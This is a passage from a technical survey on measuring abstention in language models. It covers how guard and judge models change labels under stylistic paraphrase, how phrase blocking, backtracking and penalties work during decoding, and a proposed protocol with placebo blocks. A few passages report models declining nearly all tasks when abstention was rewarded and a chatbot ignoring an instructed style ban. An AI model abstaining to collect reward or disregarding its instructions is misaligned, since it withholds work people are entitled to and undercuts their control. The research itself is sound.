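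Unfamiliar styles changed labels far more often than ordinary paraphrases did. Among replies that the six guard models had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had an ordinary paraphrase that changed the label. When the researchers rewrote replies in legalese, Shakespearean English, pirate talk and an overly dramatic style, the figure was 6% to 49%, depending on the model. Some of these rewrites may have changed the meaning, but the gap suggests that testing only ordinary paraphrases can greatly understate a scorer's sensitivity to style.

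They then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Training toward the average score made the labels more consistent, but partly by rating replies as safer overall, and accuracy fell by about 1 point. A target that accounted for the spread of the scores raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. But label changes among replies first rated safe became more common in three of the six models when the style was unfamiliar.

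A tester can find out which features influence a judge by adding them one at a time. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) added features such as apologies and citations to replies in this way, and concluded that safety judges were not robust to these changes.

### When paraphrases change the request

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied whether models give up correct answers when a user objects, and whether an internal signal accompanies the change. Eight models answered trivia questions, received an objection and replied again. The study paraphrased the user's objection, not the model's abstention. But one outcome was a form of abstention, in which the model withdrew its answer without giving another.

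The objections expressed simple disagreement, appealed to an expert, expressed distress or appealed to other people's opinions. Each of these four types had five wordings that were supposed to be equivalent. The original wordings produced withdrawals in 0.9% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for three of the four new ones.

The wordings with high rates omitted the explicit request to reconsider. The original simple objection was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", while one paraphrase was just "That doesn't sound right to me." Without the request, models often responded to the objection itself. When the user said that the model's friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends. The judge had counted such replies as withdrawals. In a second round of grading, replies that disputed the user's premise in this way made up 50% to 99% of the original withdrawals, depending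 on the model.

Rewording a question can cause the same error in a test of epistemic abstention. The same name answers both "Who won the Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" and "You must remember who won the Rosenblatt Award in 2010." But a model might respond to the second by explaining that it doesn't have memories as people do, and a scorer could count that as an abstention.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found a similar difficulty. When the search evidence was neutral, the model gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often if a user insisted on a claim than if the user gave no hint. But the user had also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the scorer counted an inability to confirm it as abstention. The increase may therefore reflect the request as much as the user's insistence.

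Changes that add no request can have very little effect on abstention. In the experiments by Chandradevan and colleagues, two models abstained an average of 79.4% of the time when a search tool returned an empty list and 79.5% when it returned a bare "no result" token.

Using several wordings still helped Aamir and Bin Adil correct an earlier result. With one sentence for each type of objection, they had found that emotional objections made Llama-3.2-1B switch to wrong answers much more often than simple ones. The difference disappeared when they used five wordings of each type, so the earlier finding had depended on the particular sentences.

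The researchers did not replace the faulty paraphrases, because they had committed to the wordings before collecting data and did not want to adjust them to the results. A pilot on separate questions could have revealed the problem before they committed. It would need to test every wording on the same questions and report the rate for each, because an average over five wordings can hide one that changes the request.

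## How phrase blocking works during generation

Phrase blocking limits what a finished model can write, whereas a paraphrase set changes the sentences that a tester puts into training or gives to a scorer. To block phrases, the tester lists stock ones such as "I don't know", and a program stops the model from completing any of them while it generates a reply. The model stays the same, so the tester can compare its replies to the same questions with and without the block.

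### The algorithm

Before each new token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum covers every token u

A token with a score of minus infinity has a probability of zero, because exp(−∞) = 0. Phrase blocking gives a token this score at the moment when the token would complete a listed phrase. vLLM's *logits_process*, part of the source code of a program for running language models, does this as follows:

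1. Before generation starts, the program converts each listed phrase into a sequence of tokens.
2. The model computes its scores for the next token.
3. For each phrase of n tokens, the program compares the last n − 1 tokens of the reply with the first n − 1 tokens of the phrase.
4. If they match, the program adds minus infinity to the score of the phrase's last token.
5. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the decoding rule picks a token, and the process returns to step 2.

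Suppose "I don't know" consists of the three tokens "I", "don't" and "know". When the reply so far ends in "I don't", the program blocks "know" for one step. The model can still write "know" anywhere else. A one-token phrase has no earlier tokens to match, so vLLM blocks it at every step.

Generation software often includes another setting, no-repeat blocking, that uses the same mechanism without a fixed list. At each step, it blocks any token that would complete an n-token sequence already in the text. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) used it to keep damaged reasoning models from looping. It is unsuitable for a test of abstention because it allows "I don't know" the first time. In an example from Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation for a popular software library, the small model DistilGPT-2 wrote "I’m not sure" both with and without a ban on repeated two-token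 sequences. The library's version also counts the prompt as part of the text, so if the prompt includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure, no-repeat blocking could prevent that reply.

### Why the block comes late

Let B be the set of tokens blocked at a given step, and p(B) their total probability. Removing them from the sum in the softmax formula gives each allowed token v a new probability:

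p′(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(B))

The table applies this to an invented model that has just written "I don't".

| Next token | No block | "know" blocked | "know" and "have" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| have | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0 |
| think | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

With "know" blocked, "have" becomes the most probable token, at 0.20/0.38 or about 0.53. The reply will then probably continue as "I don't have enough information", which is another abstention.

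The probability of every allowed token grows by the same factor, so "have" stays two and a half times as probable as "think". Here the factor is only 2.6. If "know" had started with a probability of 0.999, the factor would be 1,000, and a token with a probability of 0.0005 would rise to 0.5. Blocking a word that had nearly all the probability can therefore produce very odd continuations.

The main flaw is that the block acts only after the model has written "I don't". Very few natural sentences begin with "I don't" and go on to name the winner of an award, so the model is already likely to abstain in other words. If the tester also blocked "I don't have", the model would switch to a phrase like "I don't think I can say". However many such phrases the tester added, the block would not affect the step that mattered, when the model wrote "I" instead of the first word of an answer.

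In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) make the same point about bans in general. A ban changes only which token comes next, and through that the rest of the text, but it doesn't change the model's internal state at a given point in the text.

Hugging Face's documentation gives an example of a model getting stuck in this way. Given the prompt "The full name of Donald is Donald", GPT-2 wrote "J. Trump Jr". With a strong penalty on "Trump", it wrote "J. Donald", because it had already produced the "J." when the penalty took effect. The documentation recommends beam search, a decoding rule that develops several partial texts at once and can drop one that has run into a penalty. With beam search, GPT-2 wrote "Rumsfeld", which names a different man from the one it first named, but the text is coherent.

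### Matching every spelling

The program compares tokens, so a small difference in spelling can let a phrase through. "I don't know" needs at least 12 entries on the list, because the "I" can be capital or small, "don't" can have a straight apostrophe, have a curly one or be written out as "do not", and the phrase can come with or without a space in front. DistilGPT-2, for example, wrote "I’m not sure" with a curly apostrophe, which a ban typed with a straight one would have missed.

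The space matters because many tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. Lightrun's *does the bad words ids argument in the generate function works* describes a help thread in which a user wanted to keep "save" out of GPT-2's text. The ban covered the token for "save" without a space, but in the middle of a text GPT-2 uses the token that includes the space.

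vLLM tries to handle this automatically by converting each phrase both with and without a leading space. However, it keeps the second version only if that version starts with a different token and has the same number of tokens. Suppose a tokeniser splits "unsure" into "uns" and "ure" at the start of a text but has a single token for "unsure" after a space. vLLM would then list only the two-token version, and the model could write "I am unsure" freely. The code does nothing about capitals or apostrophes, so the tester has to list those variants.

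Even a ban on every listed spelling of a phrase can miss other ways of producing the same text. A model that normally writes "know" as one token can usually also build it from smaller tokens, and a ban on the usual sequence would not catch this. The safest check is to search the finished replies for the listed phrases as plain text, ignoring capitals and treating straight and curly apostrophes alike. Any match means the list of banned sequences was incomplete.

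A list can also block too much. The hedged answer "I don't know for certain, but I believe it was Michio Sugeno" triggers the ban on "I don't know" at its third word, just as a plain abstention does, because the program acts before the model has written the rest of the answer.

### Moving the ban to another place

A tester could ban the single token "know" throughout the reply. This is simple, but it rules out "Historians know that..." in an ordinary answer and still permits "I have no idea". Banning only the first token of a multi-token word is worse. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic". If a tokeniser splits it into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token removes every word that begins with the token "cat".

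#### Backtracking

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove overused phrases, such as "voice barely above a whisper", from fiction written by language models. Their program, the Antislop Sampler, lets the model write a banned phrase in full. The program then deletes the phrase, returns to the position of its first token, lowers the probability of that token and samples again. If "I don't know" were banned and a reply began with it, the program would return to the start of the reply, where the model could still answer the question.

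The choice between these methods can completely change the result. Suppose the invented model begins 60% of its replies with "I don't" and the other 40% with an answer, and continues "I don't" with the probabilities in the table above. The next table compares banning the last token, backtracking, and a slower method in which the tester throws away any reply that contains the phrase and generates a new one from the beginning.

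| Method | Begins with an answer | "I don't know" | "I don't have" | Other "I don't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 40% | 37% | 12% | 11% |
| Ban on the last token | 40% | 0% | 32% | 28% |
| New reply from the beginning | 64% | 0% | 19% | 17% |
| Backtracking | 77% | 0% | 12% | 11% |

Banning the last token never turns an "I don't" reply into one that opens with an answer. Backtracking turns every "I don't know" reply into one that opens with an answer, because this model has only two ways to begin. Generating a new reply does so only some of the time, because the new reply can also begin with "I don't". It is the only one of the three methods that preserves the relative frequencies of all the permitted replies.

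Under greedy decoding, the model always begins with "I", its most probable first token. If only the last token of "I don't know" is banned, the model produces "I don't have" in reply to every question, whereas with backtracking it answers every question. Its abstention rate is therefore 100% or zero depending on the blocking method, which a tester omits by reporting only that "I don't know" was blocked.

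Backtracking also overblocks. Lowering the probability of "I" at the start of a reply makes "I don't know" less likely, but it has the same effect on hedged answers such as "I believe it was Michio Sugeno". If a model begins most of its hedged answers with "I", backtracking would change how often it hedges as well as how often it abstains.

The strength of the ban, s, can be set from 0 (no ban) to 1 (in effect a complete ban). The program multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), then discards tokens that are much less probable than the leading one, a rule called min-p. Paech and colleagues give the example of an essay on tapestry weaving with "tapestry" banned at s = 0.2. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about 5% as probable, below the 10% that min-p requires in this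 example. "Tapestry" is the only candidate left, so the model writes it again, and the program ignores the violation to avoid an endless loop.

A weak ban is sensible for an essay on tapestries, but it would spoil a test of abstention. A model trained on one fixed sentence may give the first token of that sentence a probability of 0.99, and a weak ban would let the sentence through in the cases where training has made it most likely. A tester using this program should set s to 1.

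In creative writing, the sampler removed all occurrences of up to 8,000 banned patterns from the output of Gemma-3-12B, and a GPT-5 judge rated the writing slightly better than before. When Paech and colleagues banned single tokens instead, the quality score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100 with 8,000 patterns on the list. However, backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. A list of abstentions would normally have a few dozen entries, so the slowdown should be far smaller. The sampler also accepts general patterns in place of exact phrases, which would let a tester ban a grammatical frame, such as "I have no" followed by any word and "of that".

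#### Penalties

A penalty lowers a token's score by a fixed amount instead of setting it to minus infinity. Adding a negative number b to the score multiplies the token's probability by exp(b) before renormalisation. In the invented example, a penalty of b = −2 on "know" reduces its probability from 0.62 to 0.18 and raises that of "have" from 0.20 to 0.43. A penalty of b = −10 reduces the probability of "know" to less than 0.0001.

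Under sampling, a mild penalty makes the phrase rarer, so the tester can see how the replies change as the penalty increases. Under greedy decoding, the change is abrupt, because any penalty stronger than about −1.1 puts "know" below "have" and works exactly like a ban. Like the basic block, Hugging Face's sequence penalty acts only on the last token, so it takes effect just as late. The documentation suggests penalising the beginnings of phrases too, but a penalty on "I don't" would also affect replies such as "I don't think anyone received it that year".

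#### Asking the model to avoid the phrases

The tester can tell the model which words not to use. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, measured how well this works using Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They gave two models 194 cards from the Italian version of the game. A description passed if it avoided the forbidden words, words with the same root, and the target word.

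| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking after each forbidden word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Instructions worked well when the model could reason first and less well when it could not. The bans nearly eliminated the forbidden words. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word, which neither the instruction nor the bans ruled out.

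In a test of abstention, a model may take the instruction "Do not write 'I don't know'" to mean that it has to give an answer. The instruction then changes the task as well as the wording, and better compliance can't fix this. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, make a related objection to bans in prompts. If a model fails under such a ban, the tester can't tell whether it disobeyed the rule or lost its ability to do the task. Blocking the phrase during generation keeps the prompt the same, although it can disturb the reply in other ways.

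### What blocking does to the rest of the reply

#### Bans that catch innocent words

Candussio and colleagues banned tokens in advance by reducing each forbidden word to its stem, then banning every token that began with the stem or formed the beginning of it. This worked badly for idioms. One card had the target word "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, and its forbidden list included "per la miseria", roughly "what misery". The program treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words, so it masked 2,171 tokens, including tokens for "permitting" and "larghezza" (width).

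Blocking removed an average of 469 of the model's 262,145 tokens per card. Even 2,171 tokens are less than 1% of the vocabulary, but the damage was greater than that share suggests because the blocked tokens included "per" and "la", which occur in almost every Italian paragraph. This method would work especially badly for abstentions, which consist almost entirely of common words. Splitting "I do not know" into its parts would ban "I", "do" and "not". The researchers' backtracking method avoided the problem by waiting until the model had generated a complete banned word, then blocking only that word's first token at that position.

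Both kinds of ban had side effects. Under a ban, 6.35% of descriptions switched from Italian to another language, while none did under an instruction. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave away the target word in 17.5% of its descriptions under either ban, compared with 12.9% with no restriction and 3.1% under the instruction. Some descriptions were fluent but unrelated to the target. For example, under a ban, Gemma described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

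The bans did not lower overall quality, though. People guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written under a ban, compared with 23% of those written under an instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the bans led the models to use less obvious but more precise wording.

#### Bans in the middle of a word

The position of a ban within a word can matter more than its strength. *Decoding-Level Taboo* is a stress test that uses no phrase list. Whenever the model's preferred token would start a new word, the program masks the most probable tokens, and the model must use the next most probable one. Kamijo and colleagues also tested masking in the middle of words, using 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B got 1% right, compared with 81% under stronger masking at the starts of words.

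They measure the strength of each intervention, in bits, by how much less probable the replacement is than the token the model preferred. In the invented example, replacing "know" with "have" has a strength of log₂(0.62/0.20), or about 1.6 bits. Gemma could tolerate stronger interventions on average at the start of a word, where it could choose another word, than in the middle of one, where it had to finish a fragment it had begun.

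The basic phrase block can cause the same damage. If "unsure" is split into the tokens "uns" and "ure", a ban on "ure" takes effect only after the model has written "uns", which it then has to complete as "unsettled", "unspecified" or something that isn't a word. To avoid this, a tester can use backtracking or ban the first token of the phrase's last word, provided that token doesn't begin too many other words.

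Masking at the starts of words also did considerable harm. With only the top token masked each time, answers to the mathematics problems became about 1.4 times as long. Kamijo and colleagues examined 64 problems that Llama-3.1-8B normally solved but failed under this mask. The model repeated itself or never reached a final answer more often than it made a single arithmetic slip, which was rare. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model kept only about half of their correct answers.

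These figures come from a mask that acts at nearly every word. A phrase block may act only once in a reply, so its effects should be much smaller. The figures do show that interfering with a model's wording can stop it from stating a fact it could otherwise give. The masking method recognises the start of a word by a marker in the token, usually for the space before it. Kamijo and colleagues note that this can miss the first token of a reply, which often determines whether the model abstains.

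#### Bans that produce fragments

A model may get around a ban by misspelling the banned word instead of using a synonym. Kim and Choi told models to love a certain animal and asked them to continue lists of numbers or symbols. When the researchers banned the symbols used in the lists, including all digits for the number lists, the models often wrote the animal's name. When the researchers banned the name too, fragments of it mostly made up 70% to 100% of the share it lost. A model told to love snails wrote "snai", and after a ban on "sna" it wrote "snill", "snoo" and "snip". Words with related meanings hardly increased.

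Misspellings are probably less common in full sentences than in the lists these models were writing, where a word fragment fits as well as a whole word. But a tester should still look for replies like "I don't knoww", which a person would read as an abstention but a phrase list would miss.

#### Bans that lower accuracy

Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2026) measured how no-repeat blocking affects factual content in *CoLMbo-SV*. Their model compares two voice recordings, writes a report that cites acoustic measurements, and concludes whether the speaker is the same. In a test on 200 pairs of recordings, the model already had a mild penalty on repeated tokens. Adding a ban on repeated four-token sequences reduced the share of reports with no conclusion from 8.0% to 0.5%, because the model no longer ran out of space by repeating itself. But the share of cited numbers that matched the recordings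 fell from 72.8% to 67.8%. The researchers attribute this drop to the ban's effect on the names of acoustic features, which an accurate report has to repeat.

Banning a fixed list of abstentions would interfere with far fewer sentences. However, the numbers in these reports became less accurate when the ban affected the words around them, even though the numbers themselves were not banned.

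## Using phrase blocking as a control, and the limits of the result

Blocking a stock refusal phrase should eliminate many of a model's abstentions if they depend on that phrase, but most should remain if the model can decline in other words. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have blocked a list of phrases to test epistemic abstention and compared the result with a placebo block. The protocol below is therefore based on how blocking works and on studies of related interventions, and nobody has validated it yet.

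### The nearest published experiments

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that could either write code to solve a programming problem or abstain by producing one fixed marker. After training alongside a second model that looked for bugs, it abstained much more often than the comparison models. To test whether it was declining the right tasks, Agarwal and colleagues blocked the start of the marker during generation, which forced the model to attempt every task. Its code failed on 86% of the tasks it had previously declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, it failed on 99% of the tasks it had previously declined and 85% of all tasks.

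These figures understate the difference because "all tasks" includes the declined ones. Before the suppression, 28.6% of the replies on the first set were failed attempts. If the suppression left those attempts unchanged, the other 29.4 points of failure came from declined tasks, which means the model had declined about 34% of the set. It would then have failed on about 43% of the tasks it chose to attempt, half the rate for the tasks it declined. For LiveCodeBench, the same calculation gives 79% for attempted tasks and 99% for declined ones. These estimates ignore replies that ran out of space.

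The result is good evidence that this model declined tasks it would have failed. It doesn't show whether the abstentions depended on particular words, because the marker was the only way to abstain, so blocking it removed that option. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar test that forced answers by leaving the offer to abstain out of the prompt.

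Researchers have also blocked lists of words to shorten the working that reasoning models write out before they answer. These models often write "wait" before they check a step. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method called NoWait, which blocks 17 such keywords.

Removing the word "wait" doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour, because a model can reconsider a step without writing it, as Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed almost absent in 17 cases. Another model they tested rarely used "wait" but often began sentences with "but" or "perhaps".

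### The conditions

The tester runs the same questions under three conditions.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No block | Which questions the model normally declines |
| Abstention block | How many of those abstentions depend on the listed phrases |
| Placebo block | How much blocking itself disturbs the replies |

Each condition needs both questions that call for abstention and questions that don't, with the same prompt and decoding rule across conditions. The tester should compile the list of blocked phrases from the model's abstentions on separate questions and fix it before the test, since otherwise it is easy to keep adding phrases until the result looks right. The report must also name the blocking method, because different methods can give opposite results.

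A good placebo is hard to build. It should block phrases that are as common as the abstention phrases but unrelated to abstaining, such as "in the" or "the award". But a reply that consists only of "I don't know" contains none of these phrases, so the placebo leaves it unchanged. A placebo that rarely takes effect will seem harmless for that reason alone. The tester should therefore record how often each block takes effect, how early in the reply it does so, and how much probability it removes, and choose placebo phrases that match the abstention block on all three.

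Where abstentions are too short for this, the tester can run a similar check on the model's answers by blocking common openings such as "The answer is". This shows whether an early block stops the model from giving an answer it would otherwise give. If many correct answers become wrong or nonsensical, the main block probably also removed some abstentions by disrupting the model's output in the same way.

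A second run without any block is also useful, because a model may decline a question once and answer it the next time. Greedy decoding reduces this variation but may not remove it.

### Scoring and sorting the replies

The scorer can't detect abstentions by searching for phrases that the tester has blocked. Kim and colleagues used seven phrases to detect abstentions: "unknown answer", "answer is unknown", "unable to answer", "no answer", "cannot answer", "don't know" and "do not know". If a tester blocked these phrases and then searched for them, the measured abstention rate would be zero whatever the model wrote.

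A judge model is a better choice. The judge prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses missing knowledge or high uncertainty, or points out a problem with the question. A tester should remove the prompt's stock examples, such as "I don't know", because they would make abstentions easier to recognise when those phrases are allowed than when they are blocked.

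People should also check the judge separately in each condition. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from a model before and after reinforcement learning, to see how often it revised its reasoning. According to the experts, the revision rate rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. With one judge model, the measured rate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while with another it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%. The first judge greatly overcounted revisions in the earlier model's text, which reversed the direction of the change. A judge that misses unfamiliar abstentions could similarly make a block look more effective than it was.

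Each reply then goes into one of four groups:

- a reworded abstention;
- a correct answer;
- a wrong answer;
- broken text, such as an unfinished sentence or endless repetition.

Some replies are hard to classify as answers or abstentions. The simplest rule for a partial abstention, which declines and then offers a guess, is to count it as a hedged answer in every condition. Wen and colleagues don't count ignoring or reframing the question as abstention, so those replies should be noted separately. "I don't knoww" should also be noted separately, because it is still an abstention but doesn't show that the model can decline in other words. Any reply that accepts a question's false premise and answers is wrong.

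### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions that call for abstention and 200 that don't. The table shows how often the model abstains.

| Condition | Should abstain (200) | Should answer (200) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 140 (70%) | 20 (10%) | 60 points |
| Abstention block | 92 (46%) | 12 (6%) | 40 points |

With the refusal phrases blocked, 90 of the original 140 abstentions remain abstentions, 40 become answers and 10 become broken text. The model also abstains on 2 questions it previously answered, bringing the total to 92. The retention rate is 90/140, or 64%. It excludes the 2 new abstentions because it measures only the share of original abstentions that remain.

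Under the placebo block, 133 of the 140 abstentions remain (95%). The abstention block removed 50 abstentions and the placebo removed 7, so on at least 43 questions the model still abstained under the placebo but not under the abstention block. The difference of 31 percentage points is far too large to be chance, since its standard error is at most about 5 points. If the placebo took effect about as often as the abstention block, general disturbance explains little of the loss of abstentions.

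The 10 broken replies make the retention rate somewhat uncertain. If all 10 would have been abstentions without the disturbance, retention would be 71%. Leaving them out gives 90/130, or 69%. A tester should report the counts so readers can see how much this choice changes the rate.

Blocking the phrases reduced abstention by 34% on questions that called for it and by 40% on the others. Removing about the same share of abstentions from both groups shrinks discrimination by that share too, even if the model is as good as before at choosing which questions to decline. The fall in discrimination from 60 to 40 points could therefore be misleading. In signal detection terms, d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.45, with a standard error for the change of about 0.23 if we treat the two runs as independent. This is only weak evidence that the model became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The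 criterion rose from 0.38 to 0.83, so the model clearly became less ready to abstain.

Scoring errors could also explain some of the loss. Suppose the judge recognises nearly all abstentions in stock wording but only 80% of reworded ones. Then the 90 surviving abstentions it found would imply a true total of about 112, and retention would be 80%. People can check for such errors by reading all 50 responses counted as lost abstentions.

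### Separating the effects of a decoding constraint

A single before-and-after comparison can combine several effects into one number. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) is a good example of how to separate them. In the experiment, small models had to choose the right software tool for a user's request from a list of ten, or reply "None" if no tool was suitable. Developers often restrict such models to a listed name or "None", which limits the choice of tokens and also ends the reply after one line.

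Lee tested these two effects in three conditions with the same prompt. In the first, the model wrote freely for up to 256 tokens. In the second, it had to stop after the first line. In the third, it had to stop after the first line and could use only the permitted names. Each of the 200 requests had two versions, one with a suitable tool on the list and one without. Three versions of Qwen3 handled them in English and Korean, with five runs of each, for 36,000 replies across the three conditions. Unlike a phrase block, the restriction to permitted names always left the model free to abstain. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on requests that called for abstention.

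| Model and language | Stopping after one line | Restricting the names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

For the smallest model in Korean, stopping the reply early did a lot of damage, and the restriction undid nearly all of it. Comparing only free and restricted writing would therefore have shown almost no effect.

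Lee then examined the 698 wrong replies that the restriction had turned into correct abstentions. In 545 of these, the earlier reply contained no readable answer, and in none of them had the scorer rejected a correct decision because of its form. Lee concludes that the restriction made replies readable but did not improve the models' judgement. This is convincing for the individual replies, but across models Lee's data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the restriction helped most where accuracy had been lowest.

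The same approach works for a phrase block. The tester should compare each changed reply with the one the model gave before the block, including for the 2 new abstentions in the example. If the model answered those questions clearly before, the block has changed its decision. If its earlier reply was unreadable, the block may only have made the text readable.

Lee's figures also show why retention has to be measured question by question. A simpler measure divides the abstention rate with a constraint by the rate without it. For the smallest model in Korean, this gives 63.5/44.0, or 144%, which hides the abstentions that were lost. The published counts imply that the constraint preserved 305 of the 440 correct abstentions (69%), removed 135 and created 330 new ones.

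In an exploratory analysis, Lee compared the harm to each reply with the probability that the restriction removed from its first token. The amount removed strongly predicted the harm above about 0.48, but not at all below it. The exact threshold may not apply to phrase blocking, but the pattern suggests that a placebo that removes only unlikely tokens could miss most of the disturbance. Lee also found that the restriction removed much more probability when prompts were in the models' usual chat format instead of plain text, so testers should run the block in the format that users will see.

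### When the abstentions survive

In the invented example, the model still abstained in 90 cases when phrases were blocked. There are several possible explanations for this besides the model recognising its ignorance and expressing it another way.

#### The list missed the model's usual phrases

Under greedy decoding, a reply with no blocked phrase normally comes out exactly as before, so its survival is uninformative. Suppose 30 of the 140 original abstentions contained no blocked phrase. All 30 would survive automatically, leaving 60 survivors among the 110 abstentions that the block affected. The retention rate among those 110 is 55%, which is more informative than the 64% rate across all 140.

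The size of this problem depends on the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of safety refusals, 72% of the 144 refusals GPT-4o gave without a reason were identical. Blocking that sentence would affect most of them. Newer models in the study varied their wording more, so the same block would miss most of their refusals and make their retention look much higher. Comparing models requires a list of blocked phrases that affects about the same share of each model's abstentions.

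#### The block acted too late

The block may leave the opening words of an abstention in place, so that the model only finishes it differently. The tester can check for this by counting how many of the remaining abstentions begin with the same words as the originals. If 70 of the 90 do, the test has mostly measured how the model finishes a sentence it had already begun. Backtracking to the start of the phrase would be a stricter test.

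#### A surface cue found new words

Model B abstains because of the form of the question, and it could word its abstentions in several ways. If its training included 25 differently worded abstentions, it could still decline every question about an award and a year when "I don't know" is blocked. High retention is therefore evidence that a model doesn't depend on one phrase, but the model may still depend on a surface cue in the question.

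An audit of a companion chatbot shows how a habit can continue in words that a ban doesn't cover. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) studied Lita, a Japanese-language chatbot that nine of their colleagues used for about a month. Lita's messages were too poetic in early testing, so its instructions came to forbid poetic language and list nine banned expressions. The instructions applied to Lita's messages but not to the separate notes it wrote about itself.

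| Text | Contains a banned expression | Sensory words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies | 1.1% | 5.35 |
| Messages that Lita started | 0.9% | 5.46 |
| Lita's notes, without the ban | 17.4% | 10.62 |
| Participants' messages | 0.0% | 2.50 |

Lita mostly avoided the banned expressions. But its messages still used words for sounds and other sensations, which weren't on the list, at more than twice the participants' rate. It also used an ellipsis in 13.0% of its replies, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that avoiding banned words is different from changing the style of the writing.

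The ban may still have had some wider effect, because sensory words were only about half as common in the messages as in the notes. But the notes were a different kind of writing, so the comparison can't show whether the ban caused the difference. The ban was also an instruction in the prompt, and the habit was a style of writing, so the audit doesn't measure how a phrase block affects abstention. It does support the general point that removing listed words can leave the underlying habit largely in place.

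In the audit, 99.5% of Lita's 184 notes began with one of two stock phrases. Ikeda and Ishikawa first thought these phrases came from the underlying model, but later found that the prompt for the notes gave both as examples. It is worth checking whether the prompt supplied a stock abstention before attributing it to training.

#### The new wording gives a different reason

Even a reworded refusal may not express a lack of knowledge. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which studied models trained with different penalties for wrong answers, sorted 44 abstentions by the reason given. In 59%, the reason was time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". The reason was the difficulty of the problem in only 23%, and a contradiction or other dead end in the reasoning in another 14%.

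These stated reasons may not be the real causes. But if a model switches to "I don't have time for this" when "I don't know" is blocked, it is still abstaining, but the meaning of the abstention has changed. A strict measure would count only reworded abstentions that still express missing knowledge or information, with meaning checked in the same way as for a paraphrase set. The tester can report this figure alongside ordinary retention.

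### When the abstentions disappear

In the example, blocking the refusal phrases turned 40 abstentions into answers. This shows that the block changed the model's behavior, but not that the model was certain of those answers or that its abstentions had been habitual and unrelated to uncertainty.

Suppose Model A, which abstains only when it lacks a fact, learned to abstain with a single sentence. If the tester blocks that sentence, the model may have no other practised way to decline. It will then produce the most probable permitted text, which could be a made-up name. Its retention would be close to zero even though all its abstentions were justified. Models B and C would also have low retention if they had learned only one sentence, and all three models could have high retention if they had learned 25. The retention rate therefore depends heavily on how many ways a model has learned to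 decline, and much less on why it declines.

Besides the selective model, Agarwal and colleagues trained a programming model that worked without a bug-finding partner and earned a small reward of 0.1 for every abstention. It abstained on 97.5% of the tasks in the first test set and on all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. The researchers suppressed the marker only in the selective model, but completely blocking the only permitted marker would reduce retention to zero in either model, even though the two chose which tasks to decline very differently.

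Encouraging abstention instead of blocking it leads to the same conclusion. *Dr. No*, which tested models on questions about images, added a fixed amount to the abstention option's score just before the model chose its answer. Larger additions made the models abstain on nearly all the unanswerable questions but lowered their accuracy on answerable ones. Additions of about 1 to 4 gave the best balance. The change came after the model had processed the image and the question, so abstention could rise sharply without any change in what the model had recognised. A ban lowers the score, and it can likewise reduce abstention without changing what the model has recognised.

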